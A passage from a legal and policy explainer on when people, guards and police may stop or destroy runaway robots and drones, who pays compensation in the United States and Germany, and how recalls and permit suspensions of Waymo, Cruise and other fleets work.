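Froomkin and Colangelo themselves raise the objection that broad self-help will lead people to destroy harmless machines. Most people can't tell what an unfamiliar robot can do, so they will tend to overestimate the danger. The law will often treat the mistake as reasonable, and a blameless owner will then have a broken robot and no legal claim.

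They would reduce the uncertainty rather than limit the right of self-defence. They propose banning weaponised robots and requiring every mobile robot to carry lights, warning markings and a registered number like a car's. The markings would show whether it had a camera or could record sound. Drones would also carry a radio chip. If a robot displayed a standard declaration that it was harmless, the law would presume that attacking it was unreasonable. According to Inverse's *Will It Ever Be OK to Shoot Down a Self-Piloting Drone?*, the draft also proposed that the law presume a trespassing drone without such a declaration to be a danger to privacy.

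The scheme depends on honest labels, and Froomkin and Colangelo concede that even a fairly small number of liars could undermine it. They suggest treating a false declaration as fraud or worse.

Even honest labels would ease fears of spying more than fears of collision. A label can show that a robot has no camera, but not whether its brakes have failed since it left the factory. For runaways, a light that came on when the robot detected a fault or lost contact with its operator would be more useful, although the robot would not detect every fault. Remote ID now provides much of the identification the two scholars wanted for drones, but it does not show people below whether a drone is filming.

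### Joe v. McBay and Boggs v. Merideth

Eric Joe was visiting his parents in Modesto, California, in November 2014 when their neighbour Brett McBay had his son shoot down Joe's homemade six-rotor drone with a 12-gauge shotgun. McBay said he believed somebody was using it to spy on him, according to the BBC's *Court decides wrangle over shot-down drone*. Joe told Vice that at the hearing McBay instead said he wanted peace and quiet. Joe produced GPS data to show that the drone had been over his parents' walnut orchard.

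The small-claims court awarded Joe $850. According to Lowering the Bar's *Man Ordered to Pay for Shooting Down Trespassing Drone*, its one-sentence order found that McBay "acted unreasonably" whether or not the drone was over his property. Froomkin (2015), however, argued in *Drone Shooting in the News* that the location mattered. He thought a shooter should be liable if the drone was not over their land, but that a trespassing drone raised harder questions about what the shooter reasonably believed and who else was at risk.

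A small-claims ruling does not bind other courts, and this one gives no reasoning they could follow. It leaves open whether a landowner could ever reasonably shoot a trespassing drone, such as one that really was filming through a bedroom window.

In July 2015 William Merideth of Hillview, Kentucky, shot down David Boggs's $1,500 drone. Merideth said it had been about 10 feet off the ground at a neighbour's house and then hovered over his own property. Boggs denied this and produced a flight record. The local television station WDRB reported that the record showed the drone hovering near Merideth's home for about 30 seconds at more than 200 feet (61 metres). Police charged Merideth with criminal mischief and wanton endangerment, but a state judge dismissed the charges.

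Boggs then asked a federal court for $1,500 and for a declaration that a landowner could not shoot a drone flying as his had been. Russell (2017), the judge in *Boggs v. Merideth*, dismissed the case without deciding that question because the claim, which he called a "garden-variety state tort claim", did not belong in federal court. Russell noted that a state court would still have to decide whether Merideth reasonably believed he needed to defend his property and whether the damage was reasonable compared with the threat. The drone's location would be only one factor in those decisions.

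Neither case established how low a drone must fly to trespass or whether a threat to privacy justifies destroying one. A homeowner who won on both points in a state court could still be prosecuted under the federal law against destroying aircraft, although Morrison Foerster's *In a Victory for the “Drone Slayer,” Federal Judge Rejects Pilot’s Attempt* (2017) noted that prosecutors had not used it against Merideth.

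### A robot about to hit a window, then a child

Suppose a Unitree G1 humanoid has stopped responding to its operator and is walking towards a shop window with its arms swinging. The model costs 85,000 yuan (roughly $12,000) in China, according to *Robot In Macau Gets “Arrested” For Harassing Pedestrian* (Chee, 2026). If the window would cost $1,200 to replace and the robot has an 80% chance of breaking it, the expected loss is $960.

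The shopkeeper could push the robot over. If the fall has an even chance of causing $1,000 of damage, the expected cost is $500, and the push is probably reasonable. If the robot had only a one-in-four chance of breaking the window, the expected loss would be $300, less than the expected cost of the push, which would then be harder to justify. Nobody does these sums on a pavement, and a court would not expect them to, but it would weigh roughly the same factors afterwards.

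Now suppose the robot turns towards a child. The threatened harm no longer has a price that can be compared with the robot's, and the shopkeeper may destroy the robot if that reasonably seems necessary to prevent a serious injury.

| Response | Likely cost to the robot's owner | To save the window | To save the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn it away by the shoulders | Little or nothing | Reasonable | Reasonable |
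| Push it over | About $500 on average | Probably reasonable | Reasonable, if it won't fall on the child |
| Smash it with a hammer | Up to $12,000 | Unreasonable | Reasonable if nothing milder will work in time |
| Shoot at it in the street | Up to $12,000 | Unreasonable | Almost never, because the shot could hit the child or someone else |

The German rule would probably lead to the same results, since destroying a $12,000 robot is out of proportion to saving a $1,200 window. The results might differ if the robot were about to wreck $9,000 of stock. Stopping it would still destroy more value than it saved, which could be a problem in an American court, but the difference is probably small enough to be allowed under section 228.

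If a shopkeeper acts reasonably in stopping a runaway robot, the robot's owner pays for its repair. A shopkeeper who smashes the robot to save a window could owe most of its value and might face a charge of criminal mischief. Force is permitted only while the danger lasts, so hitting the robot again once it is on its back with its motors off is vandalism.

### Blocking a robot that threatens nobody

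On 14 October 2026 police in Philadelphia arrested Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, after she stood in front of an Uber Eats delivery robot and refused to move. According to *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months* (Hunt, 2026), she had been doing this for months to protest against companies replacing human couriers. Police said they had received a report of "criminal mischief involving a robot" and that she ignored several orders to step aside. They cited her for disorderly conduct.

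Marvin did not claim that the robot was about to hurt anyone or damage anything, so none of the private defences applies to what she did. The loss of couriers' jobs may be a serious harm, but a person cannot prevent it by delaying a delivery. Marvin plans to contest the charge as a violation of her First Amendment right to protest. That argument would not help someone who damaged the robot.

Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia* quotes Marvin, the professor, as telling CNN, "I was under the impression that I had more rights than the robot did." Pennsylvania's Act 106 of 2020 classes delivery robots as pedestrians for traffic purposes but requires them to give way to people on foot, so the robot had to wait for her. It is less clear that she had committed any offence before the police told her to move, and her refusal seems to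 have led to the arrest.

Other people in Philadelphia have kicked the robots or tipped them over. Police warned that anyone who damages one could face criminal charges, according to Infobae's *Bloquear robots que hacen domicilios puede llevarte a la cárcel* (2026). Someone who steps in front of a robot because it is rolling towards a blind pedestrian is in a different position from Marvin, but may look much the same to an officer who arrives a minute later. That person should explain the danger at once and keep any video of it.

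### Security guards

Security guards mostly have the rights of an ordinary citizen, plus any the landowner has delegated to them. A guard at a shopping centre can refuse to let a robot in, push it back out of the door, or move it to a storeroom and call the operator. The guard can also use proportionate force to protect the building, as its owner can, but can't take the robot as evidence of a crime or search its memory.

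Some American states give guards more authority over people, such as South Carolina, where licensed guards have a sheriff's power of arrest on the property they protect. A guard there could arrest someone for steering a robot at shoppers, but this power doesn't help with a robot that nobody is controlling. Guards have even less authority over drones, because federal rules bar contractors from operating police counter-drone equipment.

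Germany's trade code limits private guards to the rights everyone has in self-defence, necessity and self-help, any self-help rights their client has transferred by contract, and any powers a statute gives them. Section 228 of the Civil Code already protects anyone who damages a dangerous robot to save another person, so a guard would rarely need more in an emergency.

The best way to give guards more control over robots is to get the robot owner's consent beforehand. A shopping centre that lets a company's cleaning or delivery robots inside can require the company to show guards how to stop them. A guard who follows those instructions doesn't need a defence, because the owner has agreed to the stop.

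### Fetching a robot from private land

A manufacturer's crew has no general right to enter someone's land to collect a robot. If the company has sold the robot, the crew needs the owner's authority to take it and normally the occupier's permission to enter the land. The sales contract can provide the owner's authority, but it does not bind a neighbour who did not sign it.

American common law gives owners a limited right to enter someone else's land and retrieve their property. They must do so at a reasonable time and in a reasonable way, and they usually pay for any damage. The right does not apply if the property got there through the owner's own wrongdoing or carelessness. This seriously limits the right for runaway robots, because when the recovery crew arrives, it may not be clear whether the cause was a hacker or a technician who skipped a brake inspection. The crew should ask the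 occupier for permission, and if the occupier refuses, the owner can ask a court to order the robot's return.

In an emergency, necessity allows the crew to enter without permission, for example if the robot's battery is smoking beside a house or the robot is still moving towards a child in the garden. They may still have to pay for a broken gate.

German law is more helpful to the owner. Under section 867 of the Civil Code (original wording on gvoon), an occupier must let the person who had control of a stray object search for it and take it away, unless somebody else has since taken possession of it. The occupier can claim for any damage this causes. If damage is likely, the occupier can also demand security beforehand, but can't make the search wait for it when delay would be dangerous. The section does not itself let a crew force the gate. Under section 869, a leasing company can demand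 the same access if its customer can't or won't take the robot back. A manufacturer that has sold the robot outright can demand access only when acting for the customer.

If a robot strays onto land and damages it, the occupier may want to keep the robot until someone pays for the damage. Froomkin and Colangelo ask whether a landholder could do this with a trespassing driverless car. An old common-law remedy let landholders hold straying animals, and sometimes objects, as security for the damage they had done, but American states differ on how much of the remedy survives.

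In Germany, section 229 allows someone to take a thing to secure a claim only if the authorities can't help in time and waiting would put the claim at risk. An occupier would struggle to meet this test when the robot displays its operator's name and phone number. Anyone who does take a thing must then apply to a court, and if they misjudged the situation, they owe compensation even if they weren't careless. Occupiers are usually better off photographing the damage, letting the crew take the robot and billing the operator.

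## Destroying a dangerous machine on the spot, and who pays

American police can probably destroy a runaway robot without a court order if it is about to seriously hurt someone, nothing milder will work in time, and destroying it is less dangerous than leaving it alone. A bystander needs much the same justification. But police act for the state, so the Fourth Amendment also applies to them, and the owner may seek compensation from public funds. Once the robot is safely in a police storeroom, the emergency is over, so the owner should normally get a hearing before anyone destroys it. To destroy a drone in flight, an officer generally also needs the federal counter-drone certificate.

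No American court seems to have ruled on police destroying a runaway robot. The closest precedents are about dogs.

### What the dog cases require

In April 1998 a Rottweiler called Immi got out of a yard in Reading, Pennsylvania, through a gate with a faulty latch. Officer Robert Eberly found her in the car park next door. Her owner, Kim Brown, saw him reach for his gun and screamed from a window that it was her dog. Eberly fired five shots and killed the dog. A stranger watching from a car said Immi had shown no aggression. Eberly said the dog had been aggressive and that he had not heard Brown before he fired.

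In *Brown v. Muhlenberg Township* (2001), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a dog is its owner's property and that killing it is a seizure, which must be reasonable. The court was deciding only whether the case could go to trial, so it assumed that the Browns' account was true. To judge whether a killing is reasonable, a court weighs how badly the officer interfered with the owner's rights against the public interest in the killing. An imminent danger can justify killing a dog even in front of its owner. But police may not kill a dog that poses no immediate danger while its owner is looking on and plainly wants it back.

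The court also refused, at that stage, to give Eberly qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless the law was already clear. The court did not require a hearing before the shooting, because the Browns could sue afterwards.

By the same reasoning, an officer would probably lose in court for shooting a stationary delivery robot while its technician runs up shouting, or while its operator is on the phone offering to switch it off.

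Courts don't require police to try every milder method first. In *Jeffrey Bletz v. Jeremy Corrie*, as summarised by Midpage, a dog's owner argued that the officer had no training with dogs and had not tried non-lethal means, but the court held that this did not make it unreasonable to shoot an aggressive dog. In a case from Battle Creek, Michigan, another appeals court recognised the owners' right but upheld the killing of their two dogs during a search. A 2017 column in Justia's Verdict criticised that result because the police could have let the owner restrain the dogs before the search.

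Police have less excuse when they had time to plan. Midpage's *Mark Brown v. Battle Creek Police Dep't* lists a 2005 case in which officers acted unreasonably by killing a motorcycle club's guard dogs that they had known about in advance. If a city has licensed a robot fleet for a year, a court might ask why its police didn't use that time to learn how to stop the robots.

If the accounts conflict, a jury may have to decide. Duane Morris' *Fourth Circuit Sends Family Dog Shooting Case to Trial* describes such a case, involving a German shepherd that allegedly lunged at an officer. A robot's own video could settle such a dispute if its memory survived the shooting.

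### Where the comparison with dogs fails

A dog and a robot are both property that moves by itself, sometimes in ways its owner did not expect, and an officer may have only seconds to decide what to do about either. Most officers can recognise a dog that is about to attack, but a delivery robot heading for a pedestrian looks the same whether it is about to brake or its brakes have failed.

Pennsylvania also has a statute that lets police kill a dog running loose if, after due consideration, they think it threatens the public. Police have no similar statute for robots on the pavement, so they have to rely on general principles.

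A robot usually has an off switch, so police will more often have a milder way to stop it than they would with a dog, and destroying it will be harder to justify. Shooting is also less likely to work on a robot, because a bullet may go through its plastic body without hitting the motors.

A court might let police destroy a robot over a somewhat smaller danger than would justify killing a dog, because a robot feels no pain and its owner can normally buy another. The owner of a delivery robot would also have trouble claiming for emotional distress, which the court in the Browns' case thought Pennsylvania would let them do over their dog Immi.

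### Two aircraft that stopped obeying

The method used to destroy a runaway machine also has to be safer than the machine itself, as the American military learned over California. On 16 August 1956 a Hellcat, an old Navy fighter converted to fly without a pilot, went out of control after leaving Point Mugu on the coast and headed for Los Angeles. The Navy asked for two Scorpion jets to shoot it down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Battle of Palmdale’*.

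Each jet carried 104 unguided rockets in two pods. The crews fired all 208 and missed. They had no proper way to aim, because the Scorpion was supposed to fire automatically and the Air Force had removed its gunsight, according to Military.com's *The Battle of Palmdale*. The rockets started fires that burned 150 acres near Bouquet Canyon, 350 in Soledad Canyon and 100 near Placerita Canyon, about 240 hectares in total. One fire threatened an explosives plant, according to *The Battle of Palmdale* by The X-Hunters, whose members look for old crash sites. Rockets also fell on the centre of Palmdale. The Hellcat eventually ran out of fuel and crashed in nearly empty desert.

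When the jets took off, the plane was flying towards a very large city and nobody could know that it would turn away, so it would be unfair to judge the decision only by where the plane came down. The last salvo is harder to defend. The crews fired it as the plane flew towards Palmdale, after all their earlier rockets had missed, and any rockets that missed this time could land on the town.

A shoot-down over Afghanistan on 13 September 2009 went much better. Operators lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large military drone, during a combat mission. It was on course to leave Afghan airspace, so a crewed aircraft shot it down in a remote area, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. The aircraft was an F-15E fighter, and a military spokesman said the order came only after operators had tried everything to regain control (Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes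 AWOL, gets shot down*). The fighter fired one guided missile, and the Reaper hit a mountainside. The Air Force had no reports of harm to civilians. Documents leaked in 2010 showed that the drone was armed and heading for Tajikistan (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9*, 2010).

Commanders had a fairly clear deadline, because they could keep trying to reconnect until the drone got close to the border. They also had a weapon that could hit the drone and empty ground for the wreck to fall on, and police in a city will rarely have either.

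In 2016 the Air Force lost control of another MQ-9 over northern Syria, and coalition aircraft destroyed it. The official statement, in *Air Force MQ-9 Reaper Drone Crashed in Syria* (2016), stressed that the drone was "not in enemy hands". Keeping equipment from an enemy may be a good military reason to destroy it, but no equivalent reason applies to a delivery robot.

The most obvious danger of shooting a robot on a street is that the bullet may miss or bounce off the road. If it hits, it may puncture the lithium-ion battery and start a fire that is difficult to put out, which is a serious problem in an underground car park. Ramming the robot with a patrol car also risks a battery fire, but the officer can predict the car's path better than a stray bullet's.

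### Who pays in the United States

Even if police were right to destroy a robot, its owner may want compensation. Under the traditional American rule of public necessity, someone who destroys property in good faith to save a community from disaster does not have to pay the owner, although someone acting from private necessity does. The rule comes from Surocco v. Geary (1853), a case about a fire in San Francisco on Christmas Eve 1849. John Geary, the city's chief magistrate, had a house blown up to stop the flames spreading, and its owner sued him for belongings he said he could have saved. The California Supreme Court ruled for Geary.

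The rule is easiest to accept when the fire would have destroyed the house anyway, because the owner loses very little. Justice Sonia Sotomayor made this distinction in 2024 about a house that police had wrecked, whose destruction she called "necessary but not inevitable", according to ABA Journal's *Are police responsible for damaging home to oust suspect?* The owner of a robot about to roll under a train also loses very little if police smash it first, but a heavy robot about to hit a pedestrian would probably survive the collision, so its owner loses something real.

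Recent cases depend on the Fifth Amendment, which requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. In Lech v. Jackson (2019), a federal appeals court held that the amendment did not entitle a Colorado family to compensation after police wrecked their house while trying to catch a fugitive. The court thought the police were using their general power to protect the public, not taking property for public use. Reason reported that the family had to demolish the house and borrow $390,000. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2020.

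Vicki Baker of McKinney, Texas, did better, but it took almost six years. In July 2020 an armed fugitive who had kidnapped a girl hid in Baker's house. Police used tear gas, explosives and an armoured vehicle, and neither the city nor Baker's insurer would pay for the damage. A jury awarded her $59,656.59 in 2022. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, reversed the award in *Baker v. City of McKinney* (2023), because the damage had been necessary in an emergency to prevent imminent harm to people.

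Baker then relied on the Texas Constitution, which requires compensation for property "taken, damaged, or destroyed" for public use. On 22 May 2026 the Fifth Circuit upheld the full award in *Baker v. City of McKinney*. The court followed a 1980 Texas ruling that innocent third parties are entitled to payment even if the police did nothing wrong. A Texas city can still plead great public necessity, but the 1980 ruling's examples were war, riot and pestilence.

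Baker agreed throughout that the police acted properly, which helped defeat her federal claim. Yet her daughter had given officers a key, a garage door opener and the gate code, according to Reason's *A SWAT Team Destroyed an Innocent Woman's Home* (2026). A robot owner who had offered police a working stop command might do better to argue, as the Browns did, that destroying the robot was unreasonable.

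Federal courts still disagree about why such owners lose. One appeals court held in 2025 that the Fifth Amendment never requires payment for damage done in carrying out a lawful search warrant. Another rejected a Los Angeles printer's claim for over $60,000 on the narrower ground that police had acted reasonably and out of necessity (Reason's *Police Destroyed Innocent People's Property—and Left Them With the Bill* (2026)). The Supreme Court refused to hear either case on 19 October 2026 (*Order List* (2026)), which leaves both rulings in place without endorsing them.

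State law may therefore matter more. Amy Hadley, the owner in the search-warrant case, is pursuing her claim in Indiana's courts under the state constitution, according to WVPE's *Supreme Court* (2026). In September, Georgia's highest court held that using its police power does not automatically make the state immune (Inverse Condemnation's *SWAT takings*).

A robot's owner usually has a weaker claim than these people, whose houses and shops were not the source of the danger. In Miller v. Schoene (1928), the Supreme Court allowed Virginia to have cedar trees cut down without paying for them, because the trees carried a disease that threatened nearby apple orchards. A delivery company whose robot has lost its brakes looks more like the owner of the cedars than like Baker. A company whose well-secured robot has been hijacked is somewhere in between, and a court's decision would be hard to predict.

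Neighbours whose property is damaged probably have the best claim to compensation. In his lawsuit, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Another Takings Case* (2023), the Los Angeles printer Carlos Pena argued that the public, not "an unlucky and entirely innocent property owner", should bear the cost of catching fugitives. That argument works just as well for a café owner whose window an officer breaks while shooting at a robot. Many insurance policies exclude damage by the government, so both the café owner and the robot's owner should check theirs.

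### Who pays in Germany

Under German police law, compensation depends first on whether the owner was responsible for the danger. In North Rhine-Westphalia, the owner of a dangerous thing is normally responsible for its condition, even if the owner did nothing wrong. If police lawfully destroy a robot because its brakes have failed, the owner gets no compensation and may have to pay for the police operation.

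Someone who was not responsible for the danger can claim compensation from the state, even if the police acted correctly. The café owner could claim, and Baker probably could have too if her house had been in Cologne. The state can then try to recover the money from whoever caused the danger. Compensation covers financial loss, but it includes unusual lost profits only where refusing them would be unfair.

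An owner also stops being responsible for a thing's condition while somebody else controls it against the owner's will. That clearly covers a stolen robot and should cover a hacked one, although a company could have trouble proving that the hacker actually controlled the robot, or that the company's own weak password was not to blame.

German courts have extended this protection to things that only looked dangerous. If police destroy a harmless humanoid because its jerky movements frightened people, the owner can claim compensation, unless the owner was responsible for the appearance of danger, for example by programming the robot to lunge at passers-by. In the United States, the owner would probably have to show that the officer's mistake was unreasonable.

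The German approach seems fairer for robots because it spares taxpayers the cost of badly maintained machines without making an innocent owner or neighbour pay for everybody's safety.

### Deciding in advance, as rocket ranges do

A rocket that goes off course can't stop safely in flight, so launch staff decide before take-off when it must be destroyed. At American government ranges, a safety officer traditionally watches the rocket's path and can send a command to blow up the rocket or shut down its engines. On some newer rockets, an onboard computer makes the decision.

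The federal rules for commercial launches, which begin with eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, call this "flight abort". The launch company must appoint a mission director, who gives final approval for the launch, and a safety official with direct access to the director. But they have little discretion once the rocket is flying. The company works out "flight safety limits" beforehand, and the safety system must end the flight when reliable live data show that the rocket has exceeded one.

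The limits are based on expected casualties. To calculate these, the company multiplies the probability of each possible accident by the number of people it would injure or kill, then adds up the results. A launch may go ahead only if the total for the general public is no more than 0.0001, or one casualty in 10,000 launches on average. The company must also consider the expected casualties if a particular failure did occur. For a rocket going off course, the limits must generally keep this figure below 0.01, whether the harm comes from the rocket or from aborting its flight.

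The rocket may also have to be destroyed before it reaches a populated area if it already has a serious fault, or before it enters a state where the abort system might not work. If the tracking data fail and the rocket could go on to break a limit, the system must end the flight. The company must allow for the delay between the violation and the abort, and design the limits to avoid an abort that would put the public at greater risk than letting the rocket continue.

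That last requirement would have been useful over Palmdale, and police could apply a rough version of it to robots. Suppose a runaway robot has a 2% chance of seriously injuring one person, or 0.02 expected casualties. An officer could fire three shots, which together have a 50% chance of stopping the robot, but each has a 1% chance of hitting a bystander. The shots would add 0.03 expected casualties and reduce those from the robot to 0.01, so the total would double to 0.04. If blocking the robot with a slow-moving patrol car had an 80% chance of success and added only 0.002, the total would fall to 0.006. These figures are invented and no officer could calculate them on the spot, but a police force could compare methods this way when it writes its instructions.

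### Would this work for robots in cities?

A city could require each fleet to name a person with the authority to stop a robot and the duty to do so when it crosses a set limit, such as leaving its permitted area or losing both its position and its connection. The robot should also stop automatically if that person can't reach it. Delivery robots don't need to carry explosives, because most wheeled robots are safe once they stop.

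Rocket companies don't have to use flight abort if they show that no foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties. A similar exemption would make sense for a small robot that moves at walking pace, because a collision with it is unlikely to cause serious harm, but a driverless lorry would need a full abort system.

The calculations would be much less reliable in a city. Launch sites are usually on the coast, staff keep people out of the danger area, and each flight has a planned path. A pavement robot may pass hundreds of people on a route that changes with every order. A city could still ask for an estimate for each model and set simple limits based on it, without requiring a new analysis before every delivery.

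The police would still decide whether to destroy the robot by force, because a company can't have its employees firing guns in the street. The city's instructions should specify which officer decides, require a call to the operator if there is time, and prohibit shooting when people are behind the robot. If the commander can't be reached and a child is about to be hurt, the officer at the scene has to be able to act alone.

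A launch company that destroys its own rocket can't ask the government to pay for it. A city could do something similar by making it a permit condition that companies agree not to claim compensation for a robot that police reasonably destroy after the company has failed to stop it. The agreement should not cover a robot that police destroy by mistake, and it could not take away the neighbours' claims. The company could also agree to pay the neighbours' claims, so that the café owner would not have to spend six years in court to get paid for a window.

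## Recalling a model or grounding a fleet

When police destroy a faulty robot, others of the same model may still have the fault. A recall covers the whole model, but people can usually keep using it in the meantime. Suspending an operating permit makes a company stop running its machines in a particular place, but doesn't repair them. Cruise faced both a recall and a permit suspension in 2023. In the United States, no federal agency can recall most robots made only for businesses.

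### How one fault becomes a recall

In autumn 2025 a driverless Waymo pulled out of a side street, passed children getting off a school bus and drove round the bus's extended stop sign. NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, opened a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage of a defect investigation. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought there had probably been similar incidents. It then sent the company a formal request for information.

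NHTSA also learns of faults from the reports companies must file after serious crashes involving automated driving. When one of its cars hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later.

If a preliminary evaluation finds enough evidence, engineers study the fault in more depth and NHTSA may ask for a recall. The legal test is whether a defect creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. If the company refuses, NHTSA can order a recall after hearing the company's case, which the company can challenge in court.

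NHTSA rarely has to order a recall. Once a company decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it has five working days to tell NHTSA, and it can't avoid the deadline by delaying the decision. Companies often call such recalls "voluntary", which only means that NHTSA didn't order them. A recall has no minimum size. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers just 105 robotaxis, whose software might not respond to heavy smoke.

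Waymo filed its school-bus recall on 10 December 2025, before NHTSA had reached a decision. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB, which investigates accidents for the federal government and can recommend safety measures but can't order a recall. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) says all of the vehicles already had the new software.

The remedy must be free, and for a vehicle it can be a repair, a replacement or a refund. If the remedy isn't ready, the company can limit how the vehicles operate until it is. Waymo did this in spring 2026 because its cars might slow for a flooded lane on a fast road but not stop. By 20 April it had tightened the cars' weather limits and changed their maps. NHTSA accepted this as an interim remedy but required an amended report describing the permanent one.

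Manufacturers normally have 60 days after notifying NHTSA to write to owners. They must then file progress reports for eight quarters and three further years, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023). Waymo owns all its robotaxis, so it has no outside owners to notify and can update every car within days.

Installing an update everywhere doesn't prove that it works. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymos because most of the reported school-bus incidents had happened after the company finished installing the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA's finding and Waymo's reply could both be true if a later update fixed what the first one missed. A growing fleet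 would also meet more school buses, so the number of incidents alone doesn't show whether the first update helped.

### Cruise in 2023: a suspension, then a recall

On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but hit the pedestrian, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath. It moved about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 7 mph (11 km/h), according to the suspension order from the California DMV (2023).

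According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software had to choose after a collision whether to stay put or pull out of traffic. It wrongly classified this impact as a side collision and chose to pull over, so the car dragged the pedestrian while trying to reach what would normally be a minimal risk condition.

The next day, Cruise showed DMV officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and didn't tell them that the car had moved again. The officials learned of the second movement from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial driverless service and driverless testing. According to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the grounds included the cars' performance and misrepresentation of safety information. If Cruise had disclosed the second movement, it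 might still have lost its permits, but it would have had a stronger case for keeping them.

The suspension took effect at once. Cruise could demand a hearing within 60 days, but doing so would not pause the order. Police could impound any car that Cruise ran under a suspended permit, a power over individual cars that a federal recall does not give them.

The order applied only in California and allowed Cruise to keep testing with safety drivers. The company also ran driverless cars in other states, and it voluntarily stopped those on 26 October. It had just estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet with the same fault driving two million miles a week, as Waymo's did two years later, would have one such collision every five to 50 weeks.

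Cruise's recall report covers 950 units of the driving software. It is dated 2 November, five working days after the company made that estimate, although NHTSA recorded the date as 7 November. The remedy was an update that would have kept the car still on 2 October. Cruise had already installed it in its test cars, which were still running with safety drivers, and promised to install it in the driverless cars before they returned to service.

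The recall dealt only with what the cars did after a collision. NHTSA was also investigating the broader question of whether the cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. Cruise had its software fix within weeks, but it never got its California driverless permits back, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Waymo in 2026: a recall with the cars still running

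Waymo's cars kept carrying passengers throughout the company's June 2026 recall, although they stayed off freeways for several weeks. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 incidents. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing off a lane. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given more weight to avoiding other hazards.

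One passenger that month, Elliot Slade, said the car sped up when it reached the construction signs and lights. Police chased it until it left the freeway and stopped in a residential neighbourhood, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

Waymo restricted freeway driving on 19 May. Its Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June, and the company notified NHTSA on 12 June, within the five-day limit. The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles able to drive on freeways without a human driver. The remedy was still under development then, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

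Four days later Waymo began installing software that was better at recognising construction zones and slowed the car when it detected one. The software also let remote assistants do more to help a car that had entered a zone. The company began returning to freeways on 25 June and finished the updates on 29 June, so presumably the first cars back already had the new software.

The fix wasn't good enough. Eight cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. On 6 November Waymo limited where its cars could go, but three more entered closed lanes on 9 November. One car also tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November the DMV banned driverless Waymos from California's freeways as an "imminent hazard", and the company then stopped driverless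 freeway trips in its other American markets.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One was for cars entering closed freeway lanes, a problem that still had no permanent remedy. The other followed a collision in May, when a car obeyed a police officer's signal to stop but drove on after passing traffic hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished the update for this second recall on 6 November, almost two weeks before filing it, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

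California's response was narrower than in 2023. The DMV banned Waymo from freeways but let it keep operating on city streets, which seems proportionate for a fault in freeway driving. Waymo had already tried its own restrictions, software changes and a recall, but road workers needed protection before the company found a fix that worked. A recall documents a fault and commits the company to a remedy, but until that remedy exists, only keeping the cars away from the danger makes people safer.

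### Robots in homes and hospitals

NHTSA can recall only motor vehicles and their equipment. To count as a motor vehicle, a robot has to be made mainly for public roads, so a pavement delivery robot probably doesn't qualify, while a road-going one like Dot might. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) covers household robots, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers medical ones, such as surgical robots and powered exoskeletons. The FAA can issue emergency orders to stop drone flights.

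| Regulator | Test for ordering a recall | When the company must report |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety, or breach of a federal vehicle standard | Within 5 working days of deciding that the defect or breach exists |
| CPSC | Defect or breach of a safety rule that creates a substantial risk of injury to the public | Within 24 hours of having information that reasonably supports that conclusion |
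| FDA | Reasonable probability of death or serious harm to health | Within 30 days of learning of a death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction; 5 working days if urgent action is needed |

The CPSC's 24-hour reporting deadline can start later if the company needs to investigate, which should normally take no more than ten working days. A company must also report an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, even if it isn't sure the product has a defect. Retailers and distributors have the same duty. In 2023 the exercise company Peloton agreed to pay a penalty of about $19 million, partly for failing to report promptly that people, pets and objects were getting pulled under its treadmills.

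If a company refuses to act, the CPSC can order it to notify the public and to repair, replace or refund the product, but only after offering a hearing. The process can take years. The CPSC brought a case against Amazon over hazardous goods in July 2021 and didn't issue its final order until January 2025.

The CPSC has a faster route for an "imminently hazardous" product, one that presents an imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness or severe injury. It can ask a federal court to seize the product, order the company to recall it, or both, even while the slower proceeding continues. Seizure would best suit a warehouse full of unsold robots, since seizing thousands already in people's homes would require finding them all first.

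The Commission may have trouble using these powers. President Trump removed three commissioners in May 2025, and by the end of August only Peter Feldman was left on the five-seat Commission. The statute normally requires three members for a quorum and allows two in some circumstances, but has no provision for one. Staff continued to negotiate recalls and issue warnings, but a robot manufacturer that refused to cooperate could challenge a single commissioner's authority to order a recall or start a court case. The administration also proposed moving the agency's work into the health department, which would require legislation.

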